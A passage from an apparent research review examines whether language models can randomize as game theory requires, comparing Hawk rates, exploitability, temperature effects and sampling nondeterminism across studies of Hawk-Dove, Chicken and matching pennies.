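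In the sampled replies where Haiku and Gemma 4 chose Left, they either reasoned that Column earns the same on average from both actions or took the equilibrium as given. They then broke the tie using the players' joint earnings, which are largest when Row collects the big prize. So these models' Left rates of 15 to 20 percent measure how often they followed one argument rather than another.

In a narrow sense, these two models mix as Column. Their choices varied when the same prompt was repeated, and at k = 4 and k = 8 the rates differed across labels and listing orders by about as much as chance would produce. But the models lack control over the probabilities, since the rates barely moved when the equilibrium rate halved.

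Top is the better reply to any Column player who chooses Left more than 1/k of the time, as four of the six models did at k = 8. Against the other two, Top would earn Row less than the other choice. Gemini played Top as Row because it expected Column to play Left often enough, but as Column it never played Left. If Gemini played itself at those rates with a $10 base, Row would average about $10 a game, compared with $18.75 in equilibrium.

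### What an informed opponent could gain

To measure how exploitable the models were, Foster split the replies to each prompt in half, used one half to find the opponent's best action, and scored that action against the other half. The opponent earned between 16 percent (against Gemini) and 56 percent (against Nemotron) more than the equilibrium payoff.

Pooled shares can make a predictable model look random. As Column, Nemotron chose the first-listed action in 95.5 percent of its replies at k = 4 and k = 8, so an opponent who knew the order of the options would usually know its move. Yet its overall Left rate at k = 8 was 47 percent, which on its own suggests a player who is hard to predict.

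West and Potts tested a worse case, an opponent that could read the model's probabilities directly. They had versions of Llama 3.1 play 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors, with the earlier rounds in the prompt. Before each round, the opponent computed how likely the model was to play each move and chose the move that beats the most likely one. A player who plays each move with probability one third breaks even against this opponent.

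No version of the model broke even, but the base models did best. The 70-billion-parameter base model lost 49 percent of rounds and won 34 percent, while Meta's instruction-tuned version of it lost 67 percent and won 17 percent. The opponent always countered the model's most likely move, so the loss rate is roughly the average probability the model gave to that move. The tuned versions became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, which West and Potts compare to human overconfidence.

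The gap was wider in a hide-and-seek game with seven hiding places, where a player who chooses uniformly escapes 86 percent of the time. The larger base model escaped in 76 percent of rounds and its instruction-tuned version in 31 percent. This agrees with the evidence that post-training narrows a model's random choices. However, the result comes from one family of models, and few real opponents can read a model's probabilities.

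In Gu and colleagues' server-inspection task, the models did not have to select a strategy themselves, because the prompt asked for equal probabilities and explained that an attacker could exploit anything else. The models still failed to follow this strategy. An attacker would succeed 96.6 percent of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9 percent against both Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 75 percent against uniform inspection. Gu and colleagues calculated these rates from the models' choices rather than by running an attacker.

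### Does something inside the models suppress equilibrium play?

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) looked for a cause in the models' internal computations. Most of their evidence concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting always gives a player a higher payoff than cooperating. The only equilibrium is therefore for both players to defect, with no mixing.

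In one study, four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families played 50 rounds against copies of themselves. When the models answered without reasoning, the three larger ones cooperated in every round, and Llama-3-8B almost always defected. The researchers then used the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate state after each layer into the answer it would give if processing stopped there. For roughly the first three quarters of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers, the lens showed defection as the more likely answer. The probability of cooperating then rose to 95 percent in the late layers before the final layer cut it to 39 percent.

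They could also control this tendency by finding a direction in the model's internal state and setting the state's component along it to chosen values, at one layer and one position in the text. This moved the probability of cooperating from 0 to 92.5 percent, which is good evidence that the direction influences the choice, at least in this small model.

The evidence that the final correction explains differences between models is weaker. According to the paper, the size of the correction matches how the models play when they reason. But Llama-3-70B, which had the highest final probability of cooperating on the lens (82 percent), defected almost every time when it reasoned in the paper's own results.

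The effect depends on the prompt's wording. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos described the same game neutrally, with "Cooperate" and "Defect" renamed "Circle" and "Square", the larger models' cooperation fell from 100 percent to between 36 and 52 percent, and the late rise in Llama-3-8B disappeared. "Hawk" and "Dove" are also loaded words and could have a similar effect.

None of this explains why models fail to mix, because nothing in these experiments links the circuit to the difficulty of choosing an action with a set probability. The circuit can push a model away from a single correct action in one well-known game, but applying the same direction to matching pennies did not control the model's choices.

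### Frequencies that come from alternating

The paper's warning about frequencies is more useful for the question of mixing. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos measured how far each pair's play was from equilibrium, with 0 meaning that both players' overall frequencies matched it exactly. In matching pennies without reasoning, the three larger models had average distances of 0.00 to 0.06. The prompt stated the 50/50 equilibrium, so the models did not have to find it.

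They reached those frequencies by alternating between heads and tails. At temperature zero, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B both had a distance of exactly 0, but one player won all 50 rounds because the two copies switched in step and their choices always matched. The losing player kept alternating even though its prompt showed that it should mismatch.

Distances this small suggest that the play was not random. If two players each toss a fair coin for 50 rounds, their counts will usually be a little uneven, and their distance from equilibrium would average about 0.13. A pair that repeatedly scores below 0.03 is matching the equilibrium frequencies more closely than random play normally would. When the models could reason privately before each choice, their average distances were 0.11 to 0.21, closer to what coin tosses would give. Those figures are compatible with random play but don't establish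 it, because they don't reflect the order of the choices.

Alternating between two actions matches the equilibrium frequencies only when each action should be played half the time. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also generated 48 games at random. Twelve had only a mixed equilibrium, and in each of those at least one player needed unequal probabilities. Most of the models' average distances from equilibrium in these 12 games were between 0.2 and 1.15, far above what chance would produce. The paper states that no model came near equilibrium in these games, which is slightly too strong, because Qwen2.5-72B averaged 0.11 and 0.12 in two of them, about as close as exact mixing would usually come in 50 rounds.

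Qwen2.5-32B came even closer in two of the games, with distances of 0.04 and 0.07, but it ran at temperature zero. A model cannot randomize at that setting, so even a close match to unequal frequencies does not prove that a model is mixing.

### Why one large study found equilibrium play

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, studied 25 models from seven developers across 38 games. Affonso lists matching pennies, for which theory predicts a mixed equilibrium, among the games in which models approximate the theoretical prediction. This seems to contradict Foster.

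The contradiction is smaller than it looks. Affonso used ordinary matching pennies, where each player should choose heads half the time. Foster's models also had overall shares near one half in the symmetric game, and their failures showed up in those shares only when the prizes were unequal. Affonso's paper reports no frequencies for matching pennies and no test of whether each choice depended on the one before, which leaves open whether something other than mixing could have produced a result near one half.

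Pooling could have hidden a failure to mix. Affonso scored games in this category by the share of rounds in which the two players' choices matched, averaged over trials. If one player chooses heads half the time, independently of the other, the choices will match half the time whatever the other player does, so even a model that always played heads would get a perfect score.

The apparent mixing could also have come from the random labels and option order. Affonso drew a pair of neutral letters for each trial and shuffled the order of the options in every round, a sensible precaution against position bias. A model that always chose the first option would then produce a random sequence of heads and tails, but all the randomness would come from the experimenter's software. Foster's models, as Row in the symmetric game, chose the first option almost every time.

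Visible history is another possible explanation. Each match lasted 20 rounds, and the prompt listed all previous rounds. Most of the models Foster tested alternated when they could see their earlier choices, and the larger models tested by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did the same in matching pennies itself. A model that alternates for 20 rounds plays heads exactly ten times.

Any of these could explain Affonso's result, and the paper does not give enough detail to show which did. Some of the 25 models may really have mixed. Affonso has published the round-by-round data, so others could check whether a model's previous choice or the order of the options predicted its next choice. Until someone does, the result is weak evidence of mixing, and Foster's repeated runs of fixed prompts are much better evidence against it.

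### What carries over to Hawk-Dove

Models' failures to implement mixed strategies in other games should carry over to Hawk-Dove, because once a model has worked out that it should play an action 40 percent of the time, it makes little difference which game the number came from. A model that picks Right because the equilibrium favours Right will probably pick Dove because the mixed ESS plays Dove 60 percent of the time.

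Failures of selection may not show up in the standard Hawk-Dove game. In Foster's game, Row should ignore its own prize, so a model that follows its own payoffs is easy to detect. In Hawk-Dove, raising V increases both the temptation to fight and the predicted Hawk rate. If V rises from 2 to 3 while C stays at 5, the predicted rate rises from 40 to 60 percent. A model that just plays Hawk more often for bigger prizes would move in the right direction and could be mistaken for one that had computed V/C. Telling the two apart would take a version in which the players value the resource differently.

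In Hawk-Dove, a model's choice also depends on how far it reasons about its opponent. With V = 2 and C = 5, a model that treats the opponent's actions as equally likely expects 0.25 from fighting and 0.5 from yielding, so it yields. If it instead expects the opponent to reason this way, it fights. Gemini 3.8 Flash took one such step as Row and two as Column, but Hawk-Dove has no distinct roles, so we can't tell from this how many steps it would take there.

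Most of the other arguments in Foster's sample favour Dove. Yielding keeps the joint payoff at 2 whatever the opponent does, while fighting risks lowering it to −3. Qwen3.8 often chose the action with the smaller maximum regret, which is the most a player could lose by picking the wrong action. In the running example, that is 1 for yielding and 1.5 for fighting. If models use the same arguments in Hawk-Dove, their Hawk rates at these payoffs should be well below 40 percent.

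## How often do language models play Hawk?

In Foster's games, models mostly argued for yielding, and in published tests most recent models yielded nearly every time. A few recent models fought much more often, and some older models fought in most of their decisions.

Most of the evidence comes from four studies, all of which use Chicken or Snowdrift. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023) tested three models that are now several generations old. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 newer models a large set of invented high-stakes situations. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) used Chicken among other games to study how models respond to information about their similarity to the other player. Affonso's study of 25 models includes two versions of Chicken among its 38 games.

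These games all have different payoffs from the running example, so each needs its own benchmark. Let G be what a player gains by fighting instead of yielding when the other player yields, and L what it loses by fighting instead of yielding when the other player fights. Fighting and yielding earn the same on average when the opponent fights with probability G/(G + L), so in the mixed equilibrium both players fight with that probability. In the running example G is 1 and L is 1.5, which gives 0.4 again.

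| Study | Payoffs (lone fighter, both yield, lone yielder, both fight) | Equilibrium Hawk rate | Decisions | Recorded result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lorè and Heydari | 10, 5, 3, 2 | 83% (5/6) | 300 one-shot choices per model in each of five settings | Sampled action |
| Kundu and colleagues | 1, 0, −1, −10 | 10% | 10 one-shot samples per model and prompt | Average over the samples |
| Cobben and colleagues | Different across 379 scenarios | No single value | One one-shot choice per model, role and scenario | Joint outcome |
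| Affonso | Not given | Unknown | Repeated rounds with visible history | Share of rounds in which the model went straight, both versions together |

The two known benchmarks are far apart, so a model that always yields in both games would miss the first by 83 percentage points and the second by only 10.

### Older models in Snowdrift

Lorè and Heydari's payoffs make fighting attractive. Fighting earns 10 points instead of 5 against an opponent who yields, and 2 instead of 3 against one who fights. Fighting is therefore the better choice unless the opponent fights more than five times in six.

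Each prompt combined these payoffs with one of five settings: a summit between two countries, a meeting between the heads of two firms, talks between industry leaders on environmental policy, two colleagues competing for promotion, or two friends choosing a code of conduct. The model had to answer with one letter, C for yielding or D for fighting. Lorè and Heydari ran each prompt 300 times at temperature 0.8, giving 1,500 Snowdrift choices per model. The prompt was fixed within a setting and each run was separate, so the share of D in one setting is a Hawk rate for one agent on one prompt, which few other studies of these games provide.

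GPT-3.5's rate of D was close to the equilibrium rate in all five settings, though the small differences were statistically significant. This match may not reflect successful mixing, because the model also chose D often in games where it should not have. In the setting with the two colleagues, its rate of D did not differ significantly between any of the four games. Those games included Prisoner's Delight, where C earns more whatever the other player does, and Stag Hunt, whose mixed equilibrium with these payoffs also puts 5/6 on D. A model that answered D about five times in six in every game would match the theory in both Snowdrift and Stag Hunt without using the payoffs.

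GPT-4 rarely varied its choice within a setting. It always yielded when the prompt described two friends and mostly fought in the other settings, much as it did in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When Lorè and Heydari asked for explanations, GPT-4 tended to mistake every game for a Prisoner's Dilemma, which would explain the similarity.

Pooling the five settings would hide this pattern. A model that always played Hawk in four settings and always played Dove in the fifth would have a pooled Hawk rate of 80 percent, close to the predicted 83 percent, even though it didn't mix in any setting.

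Of the three models, Llama 2 is the most likely to have been mixing. It played both actions in Snowdrift, and in three of the settings it yielded at a different rate in each of the four games, least often in the Prisoner's Dilemma and most often in Prisoner's Delight. Llama 2 may have recognised, as Lorè and Heydari suggest, that both actions can be justified in Snowdrift. But it also sometimes chose D in Prisoner's Delight and C in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where only one action makes sense for a player who wants points, so at least some of its variation was not strategic.

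Llama 2's Hawk rate varied with the setting even though the payoffs stayed the same. It yielded most often to a friend and next most often in the environmental talks, and it fought more as the head of a firm than as a diplomat or a colleague. However, C always meant yielding and always came first, so the prompts do not separate the effect of the game from the effect of the letters or their order. C and D are also the standard abbreviations for "cooperate" and "defect", which a model may well recognise.

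### Newer models in high-stakes stories

Cobben and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write their scenarios from entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository. Each of their 379 Chicken scenarios has two versions, one from each player's side. The model under test read each version separately and recommended an action. The stories describe the consequences in words, without numbers, so a model could not have calculated an equilibrium probability from them.

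The published results give joint outcomes. On average, both sides swerved in 77 percent of scenarios and exactly one went straight in 13 percent. The remaining 10 percent ended in a crash or included an answer that matched neither action.

These figures put limits on the Hawk rate. When exactly one side goes straight, one of the two decisions is Hawk, so the Hawk rate is at least half the share of those scenarios. It is highest if all the remaining scenarios were crashes, since both decisions are then Hawk. The table gives the resulting ranges, in percent, for ten of the models and for the average of all 15:

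| Model | Both swerve | One goes straight | Crash or unreadable | Possible Hawk rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 1–3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 3 | 0 | about 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95 | 2 | 3 | 1–4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93 | 6 | 1 | 3–4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79 | 17 | 4 | 9–13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 | 17 | 15 | 9–24 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 59 | 25 | 16 | 13–29 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 40 | 39 | 21 | 20–41 |
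| Qwen3 30B | 36 | 27 | 37 | 14–51 |
| Qwen3 8B | 27 | 31 | 42 | 16–58 |
| Average of all 15 | 77 | 13 | 10 | 7–17 |

Nine of the 15 models had Hawk rates of at most about 7 percent. Grok's true rate is probably near the top of its range, because leaving out unreadable answers did not change its overall score across the benchmark's six games. So most of its remaining Chicken scenarios were probably crashes. Leaving out unreadable answers raised Qwen3 30B's overall score from 33 to 43 percent, so such answers may make up much of its 37 percent.

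A Hawk rate of about 40 percent for Grok would match the running example's prediction only by coincidence, because the scenarios have different payoffs and therefore different equilibrium probabilities.

Grok's rate is also pooled across prompts. Each model answered each version of each story only once, so Grok could have produced this rate with a fixed answer to each prompt. Scenarios where only one side went straight do not prove randomization either, because the two sides had different prompts.

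The only evidence on individual mixing comes from a smaller test in which Cobben and colleagues ran 13 of the models five times on 278 scenarios, 50 of them Chicken. On average, 92 percent of the five results for a scenario matched its most common result. They take this to mean that models follow stable policies instead of choosing nearly at random. A fair coin would score about 69 percent on this measure, so heavy mixing was not typical. But a player who randomly picks one option 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent would score 90 percent, so the test can't rule out mixing at a low rate. The 92 percent also covers all six games, not just Chicken. The test left out Grok because its provider had withdrawn the model.

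### Why they swerve

Results from the same benchmark's Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios are evidence against the idea that these Hawk rates are low because developers trained models to be nice. DeepSeek V3.2 reached mutual cooperation in only 8 percent of those scenarios and Gemini 3 Flash in 18 percent, but both models swerved in nearly all the Chicken stories. A player who expects the other to be aggressive should defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma but swerve in Chicken. In the written reasoning of four models, arguments about preventing a catastrophe were more common in Chicken than in any of the other games.

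Cobben and colleagues also tested 14 of the models on the payoffs alone, with the actions labelled "Action A" and "Action B". Removing the story cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate of mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma from 98 percent to zero, but the model continued to swerve in Chicken.

Two of the benchmark's scores show how consistently a model swerved. They are the share of scenarios in which exactly one side goes straight and the share that reach the highest possible total payoff. A pair that always swerved would score zero on the first and about 94 percent on the second, because in 6 percent of the scenarios the total is highest when one side goes straight. Without the story, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both had exactly these scores. Even Grok came close, as its share of scenarios where one side went straight fell from 39 to 2 percent.

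This is stronger evidence against mixing than the results from the stories, because the models had the numbers needed to calculate an equilibrium, and each of these games has a mixed equilibrium with some chance of going straight. A lack of game theory knowledge is unlikely to explain GPT-5.2's behavior, since it correctly identified Nash equilibria 87 percent of the time in a separate test across the benchmark. It may have failed to implement the mix, or it may have chosen swerving as the safer move without attempting to mix.

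Not every model became more cautious. Given only the payoffs, pairs of Llama 3.2 3B agents apparently crashed in at least 70 percent of Chicken scenarios. But they also always defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma, always matched in a game that rewards choosing the same option, and always missed the best option in a game where both players should want the same outcome. These results fit a model that picks the same label every time, in which case its Hawk rate would depend on how often that label happened to mean "go straight".

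Across the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, showing the numbers alongside the story raised the share of pure equilibrium outcomes by an average of 7.7 percentage points and lowered the share of outcomes with the highest total payoff by an average of 10.6 points. Most of the change may come from the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### A promise to swerve

Models that nearly always swerve can still go straight when they have a reason. In another experiment with six models, Cobben and colleagues added a message to each side's story, stating that the other side intended to swerve. Mutual crashes rose from 6 to 26 percent. When the added text described a binding contract committing the other side to swerving, crashes rose to 38 percent.

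Going straight is the correct reply to an opponent who will certainly swerve, but both players had received the same assurance. A crash requires both to go straight, so the Hawk rate with contracts must have been at least 38 percent. The models' usual caution therefore depends partly on what they expect the opponent to do. A test that measures only the Hawk rate in the standard game would miss this.

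### Repeated Chicken

In Affonso's version of Chicken, models play repeated rounds and see the earlier ones before each choice. Sixteen of the models played against each other, against themselves and against simple programs, such as one that copies its opponent's last move. The nine most capable models played only against the programs. All the models ran at temperature 1.

The paper's risk-taking index is the share of rounds, across both versions of Chicken, in which a model went straight. The index was below 9 percent for 20 of the 25 models, which means these models nearly always played Dove.

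A rate this low also means that the models were not usually taking turns, which would have produced a Hawk rate of 50 percent. Even a model that cannot randomize could have taken turns. But the models may have had no opponent to take turns with, since programs that always go straight or always swerve never alternate.

Affonso suggests that training discourages extreme choices, but did not test this. The opponents could also explain the low rates, because swerving is the right reply to a program that keeps going straight. The index combines results from all of these opponents, so it cannot show whether any model randomized against a particular one.

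The second version of Chicken has a larger penalty for collision, so a player who followed the theory should go straight less often than in the ordinary version. The index combines the two versions, so we can't tell from it whether models did this. If they almost never went straight in the ordinary version, the larger penalty could have made little difference.

### Ten samples and a 10 percent benchmark

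Kundu and colleagues used a version of Chicken with a severe penalty for crashing. Compared with swerving, going straight gains one point if the other driver swerves (1 instead of 0) and loses nine if the other driver goes straight (−10 instead of −1), so in the mixed equilibrium each player goes straight with probability 1/10. They sampled each decision ten times, both with and without a score that told the model how similar the other player was. They first tested nine models on the Prisoner's Dilemma, then continued with five.

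Ten samples are too few to test a rate this low. A model that plays Hawk with probability 0.1 would still play Dove in all ten samples about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). A 95 percent chance of seeing at least one Hawk requires 29 samples. A model with no Hawks in ten samples could therefore be one that always plays Dove or one that mixes at the rate the theory requires.

The similarity scores affected play in Chicken mostly when they were low. A definition of equilibrium from the same paper suggests why. In it, a player who considers changing strategy assumes that the other player will make the same change with probability b, the similarity between them. With these Chicken payoffs, the definition gives a Hawk probability of

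(1 − b)/(10(1 + b)).

The probability of playing Hawk is the usual 10 percent when the players' similarity, b, is zero. It falls to about 3 percent when b is one half and to zero when the players are identical. Most of this small drop therefore happens at low similarity. A model that already swerves every time cannot lower its rate further.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the eight newer models defected essentially every time when they had no information about similarity, as the theory predicts. GPT-4o is a clearer case of individual variation. Kundu and colleagues found that it varied widely between cooperating and defecting at every similarity score, even though a player who cares only about its own payoff has no reason to mix in this game. An intermediate Hawk rate from GPT-4o in Chicken would therefore not be enough to show that it was mixing in response to the game.

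## Can a higher temperature supply the missing randomness?

A model that yields nearly every time may still give some probability to fighting. Raising the temperature would then make fighting more common, so it could be an easy way to get a mixed strategy. For a one-word answer, we can calculate this effect exactly.

### The effect on two options

A model first gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe how the software turns these scores into probabilities: it divides each score by the temperature T, exponentiates the results and scales them to add up to one. Suppose that "Hawk" and "Dove" are the only tokens that matter, and let d be the score for Hawk minus the score for Dove. The probability of Hawk is then

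1/(1 + exp(−d/T)).

The table gives this probability, in percent, for a model that leans towards Dove (d = −2) and for one that leans equally far towards Hawk (d = 2):

| Temperature | Hawk, d = −2 | Hawk, d = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | 98 |
| 1 | 12 | 88 |
| 2 | 27 | 73 |
| 4.9 | 40 | 60 |
| 10 | 45 | 55 |

To play the ESS of 0.4, the first model needs odds of 3 to 2 in favour of Dove. That means 2/T has to equal ln 1.5, or about 0.405, so T has to be about 4.9. The second model can't get there at any temperature. Raising T brings its Hawk rate down towards one half but never below it, and lowering T makes it fight even more. (If V is exactly half of C, a higher temperature brings every model closer to the ESS, which makes that case a poor test.)

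Even the first model has the right temperature for only one set of payoffs. At the ESS, the odds of fighting are V to C − V, so at a fixed temperature d would have to equal T × ln(V/(C − V)) for every payoff table. If C doubles to 10, the ESS probability of fighting falls to 0.2, and at T = 4.9 the model's d would have to drop from −2 to about −6.8. If d stayed at −2, the model would fight twice as often as it should unless someone lowered the temperature to 1.4. If instead V rises to 3 while C stays at 5, d would have to become positive.

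Economists use the same formula to describe people who usually, but not always, choose the option that pays more. In their version, d is the payoff advantage of one action, and temperature measures how far a player falls short of perfect rationality. *A theoretical framework to explain non-Nash equilibrium strategic behavior in experimental games* (2025) argues that Nash equilibria, including mixed ones, correspond to a temperature approaching zero for every player. Hawk-Dove illustrates this. With V = 2 and C = 5, the advantage of fighting is d = 1 − 2.5p when everyone fights with probability p. The population settles at a Hawk rate of about 46 percent at T = 1 and about 41 percent at T = 0.1, and the rate approaches the mixed equilibrium of 40 percent as T approaches zero.

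In that model, players mix because the payoff advantage of either action vanishes at the ESS, and extra noise pushes them away from it. The gap between a language model's scores for the two actions doesn't tend to vanish, because it depends on the prompt and not on how often opponents actually fight. Lowering the temperature just makes the language model repeat its highest-scoring answer.

### Why turning it up far enough is impractical

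Real score gaps can be much larger than 2. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for one draw from a stated distribution and found gaps of 3.75 to more than 16 between its two highest-scoring answers. They calculate that turning a gap of 14 into a 70/30 split would take a temperature near 17. A 40/60 split would take about 35, or about 9 with the smallest gap they found. The model's interface allows at most 2, which would give the less likely answer a probability of only 13 percent even with that smallest gap.

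Higher temperature limits wouldn't solve the problem, because raising the temperature also raises the probability of every other token in the vocabulary. For example, suppose Dove has a score of 0, Hawk has −2, and 100,000 irrelevant tokens have −20 each. The chance of drawing an irrelevant token is then about 0.02 percent at T = 1, 77 percent at T = 2, and 99.9 percent at T = 4.9, the temperature meant to produce the ESS.

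Truncation settings can remove the irrelevant tokens, but they can also remove Hawk. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The recommended settings for Qwen3 models, which Gu and colleagues used by default, are a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. With d = −2, that temperature gives Dove a probability of 96.6 percent. Dove alone meets the 95 percent threshold, so if the software applies temperature before top-p, it discards Hawk and the agent never fights.

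### Seven temperatures in matching pennies

Foster planned tests at seven temperatures from 0.25 to 2 for the three open-weight models, all with immediate answers and no truncation. Foster kept a temperature only if at least 95 percent of an initial set of replies were usable, and did not test a model above the first temperature it failed. Nemotron failed at 1.25 and Qwen3.8 at 1.5. Gemma 4 reached 2, where only 87 percent of its replies in the game were usable. The rest were mostly malformed or ran to the length limit.

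The table compares each model's lowest temperature with the highest one it passed. The second column shows how often, on average, replies to the same prompt gave the less common action. The last column shows the average error, in percentage points, when the prompt stated the probabilities.

| Model and temperatures | Less common action (%) | Left at k = 8 (%; equilibrium 12.5) | Error with stated probabilities |
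| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8, 0.25 to 1.25 | 9.3 → 31.4 | 57.2 → 54.2 | 17.6 → 9.5 |
| Gemma 4, 0.25 to 1.5 | 1.5 → 6.9 | 28.1 → 31.7 | 18.2 → 18.0 |
| Nemotron, 0.25 to 1 | 18.4 → 36.1 | 59.2 → 53.7 | 36.7 → 29.8 |

A higher temperature made answers to individual prompts less predictable. At a temperature of 0.25, Qwen3.8 gave the same action at least 95 percent of the time on 122 of 216 versions of the game. At 1.25, it did so on only two. But the extra variation moved the rate of Left towards one half regardless of the equilibrium. Gemma 4's rate started too high and rose further. The other two models' rates fell but stayed above one half, as we would expect from the formula for models that favour Left.

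Row's results alone would have made raising the temperature look more effective. Row should play Top half the time, and the added noise happened to move Qwen3.8 closer to that rate at k = 8, from 77 to 65 percent. Raising the temperature also barely changed the effect of listing order in Gemma 4, which chose the first-listed action 79 percent of the time at the lowest temperature and 78 percent at the highest.

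Qwen3.8 improved most when the prompt stated the probabilities. At T = 1.25, it chose the less likely letter in 19.8 percent of replies with unequal targets, close to the 17.3 percent that matching the targets exactly would give. But this overall share overstated its accuracy, because it missed the individual targets by an average of 9.5 percentage points, slightly more than at T = 1.

Gemma 4 never chose the less likely letter in its 23,040 immediate answers with unequal targets. If it had even a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so at T = 1.5, we would expect about four such answers among the 3,840 at that temperature. Its score gaps were therefore probably above 10 on most prompts, in line with the large gaps in GPT-4o. Nemotron's problem was that it preferred whichever letter the instruction named. A higher temperature can weaken a preference for the wrong letter but can't reverse it.

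### When the model reasons first

The two-option formula applies only when the model answers immediately and each action has its own token. Gu and colleagues point out that actions and tokens often don't correspond one to one. For example, "move left" and "move right" begin with the same token, so the first sampled token doesn't decide between them.

The mismatch is much greater when the model writes out its reasoning before answering. That reasoning has often settled the choice before the final answer, so temperature affects the choice mainly by changing which argument the model writes.

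The overall Hawk rate is then an average over all those arguments, so it can change with temperature in ways that the two-option formula rules out. For example, a model might have three ways to begin its reasoning at T = 1: one has a probability of 40 percent and always leads to Dove, and the other two have 30 percent each and always lead to Hawk. This model plays Hawk 60 percent of the time at T = 1, 53 percent at T = 0.5, about 39 percent at T = 0.25, and almost never near zero. So a change in temperature can take a reasoning model's Hawk rate past one half, and some setting might produce 40 percent. But the match would be a coincidence that depends on how many arguments lead to each action, and nobody could calculate the right setting from V and C.

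When models reasoned before answering, Foster tested them only at T = 1 or the provider's default, apart from a small set of runs at temperature zero. The best evidence on higher temperatures therefore comes from tests of random-number generation. Gu and colleagues asked Qwen3 models, which reasoned first, for uniform and Gaussian (bell-curve) random values at seven temperatures from 0 to 2. In separate runs they varied top-p from 0.1 to 1 and top-k from 10 to 10,000, and switched top-k off. No setting produced samples that passed as random draws from the target distribution. The closest was a Gaussian sample at T = 1.8, but a truly random source would deviate that far from the target less than once in ten million tries.

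Higher temperatures made the digits more even, but Qwen3-8B kept favouring the same ones, such as 7 and 5. Gu and colleagues then tried temperatures from 2.5 to 10. The samples still failed, and many replies were unusable because the model no longer put its number in the requested format. It also began to produce enormous numbers. As with Foster's immediate answers, replies became unreadable before the choices came close to the target.

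### Temperature zero

At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software normally takes the highest-scoring token, which is always Dove when d = −2. Hydari and Iqbal note that the software typically breaks exact ties by taking the token that comes first in the vocabulary, so even a tie doesn't produce a random choice. Foster ran the open-weight models at T = 0 only to see how labels and listing order changed their choices, and excluded these runs from the tests of mixing.

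Yet a model on a server can give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different texts (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they split, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

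The differences come from rounding. Computers store only a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The scores for one person's prompt therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), these differences can change which token scores highest when two are nearly tied.

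When Thinking Machines switched to routines that give the same result whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. These routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to process 1,000 requests in a test with a smaller model. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that serving software has begun to adopt such routines, so this source of variation may become less common.

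Rounding errors are far too small to close a score gap of 2, so they wouldn't make a model with a clear preference for Dove answer Hawk. They are more likely to change the answer after a long argument, because there are many chances for two tokens to be nearly tied, and one changed token can lead to a different conclusion. A reasoning agent could therefore play both actions at temperature zero, but its Hawk rate would depend partly on how busy the server was, which has nothing to do with the game.

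### Does sampling noise belong to the agent's strategy?

An agent with d = −2 that answers immediately at T = 1 fights 12 percent of the time. We can reasonably call this a mixed strategy with a Hawk probability of 0.12. An opponent who knows the model, the prompt and the temperature, but not the state of the random-number generator, can do no better than guess Dove and be wrong 12 percent of the time. To that opponent, the agent is equivalent to a person who rolls a hundred-sided die and fights on 12 or less. Deploying the model also requires software that picks its tokens, so it seems natural to count both as parts of the agent.

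The problem is that the experimenter sets the temperature. Raising it from 1 to 2 increases the agent's Hawk rate from 12 to 27 percent, although neither the game nor the model's scores have changed. Prompts don't normally mention the temperature, so the model can't allow for it. Gu and colleagues emphasise that sampling happens outside the model, and call the resulting variation an uncontrolled "illusion of stochasticity". They accept that such variation can be useful where any variety will do, as when a model proposes changes to a program in an evolutionary search. But a mixed equilibrium requires a specific probability for each action.

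If d were negative and the software allowed only the two answers, an experimenter with access to the scores could measure d and set the temperature to give exactly 40 percent. But the experimenter would then be choosing the mix, and would have to repeat this for every new payoff table. Drawing the action at random without the model would be simpler.

Sampling noise should count as part of the agent's strategy when calculating what an opponent can gain, because only the probabilities matter to the opponent. But it is poor evidence that the agent can randomize, because the agent doesn't control those probabilities. A person who rolls a die also uses an outside source of randomness, but they control the probabilities by deciding which numbers mean Hawk, and they can change that rule when the payoffs change.

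Experimenters could check for this kind of control by running the same prompt at several temperatures. If an agent fights 40 percent of the time because it is following a rule, its Hawk rate should stay near 40 percent at every temperature that leaves its replies coherent. If the rate changes with temperature, at least some of the mixing comes from that setting.

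## Can an external randomizer or a written procedure do the mixing?

A model that can't control its own probabilities can still follow a rule that turns a random number into an action. To play the ESS of the running example, it needs a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. It plays Hawk if the number is below 0.4 and Dove otherwise. If the payoffs change, only the cutoff has to change.

The procedure can fail at any of four steps. The model has to work out the cutoff, ask for a random number, apply the rule correctly and play the resulting action. The first step is selection, and the other three are implementation.

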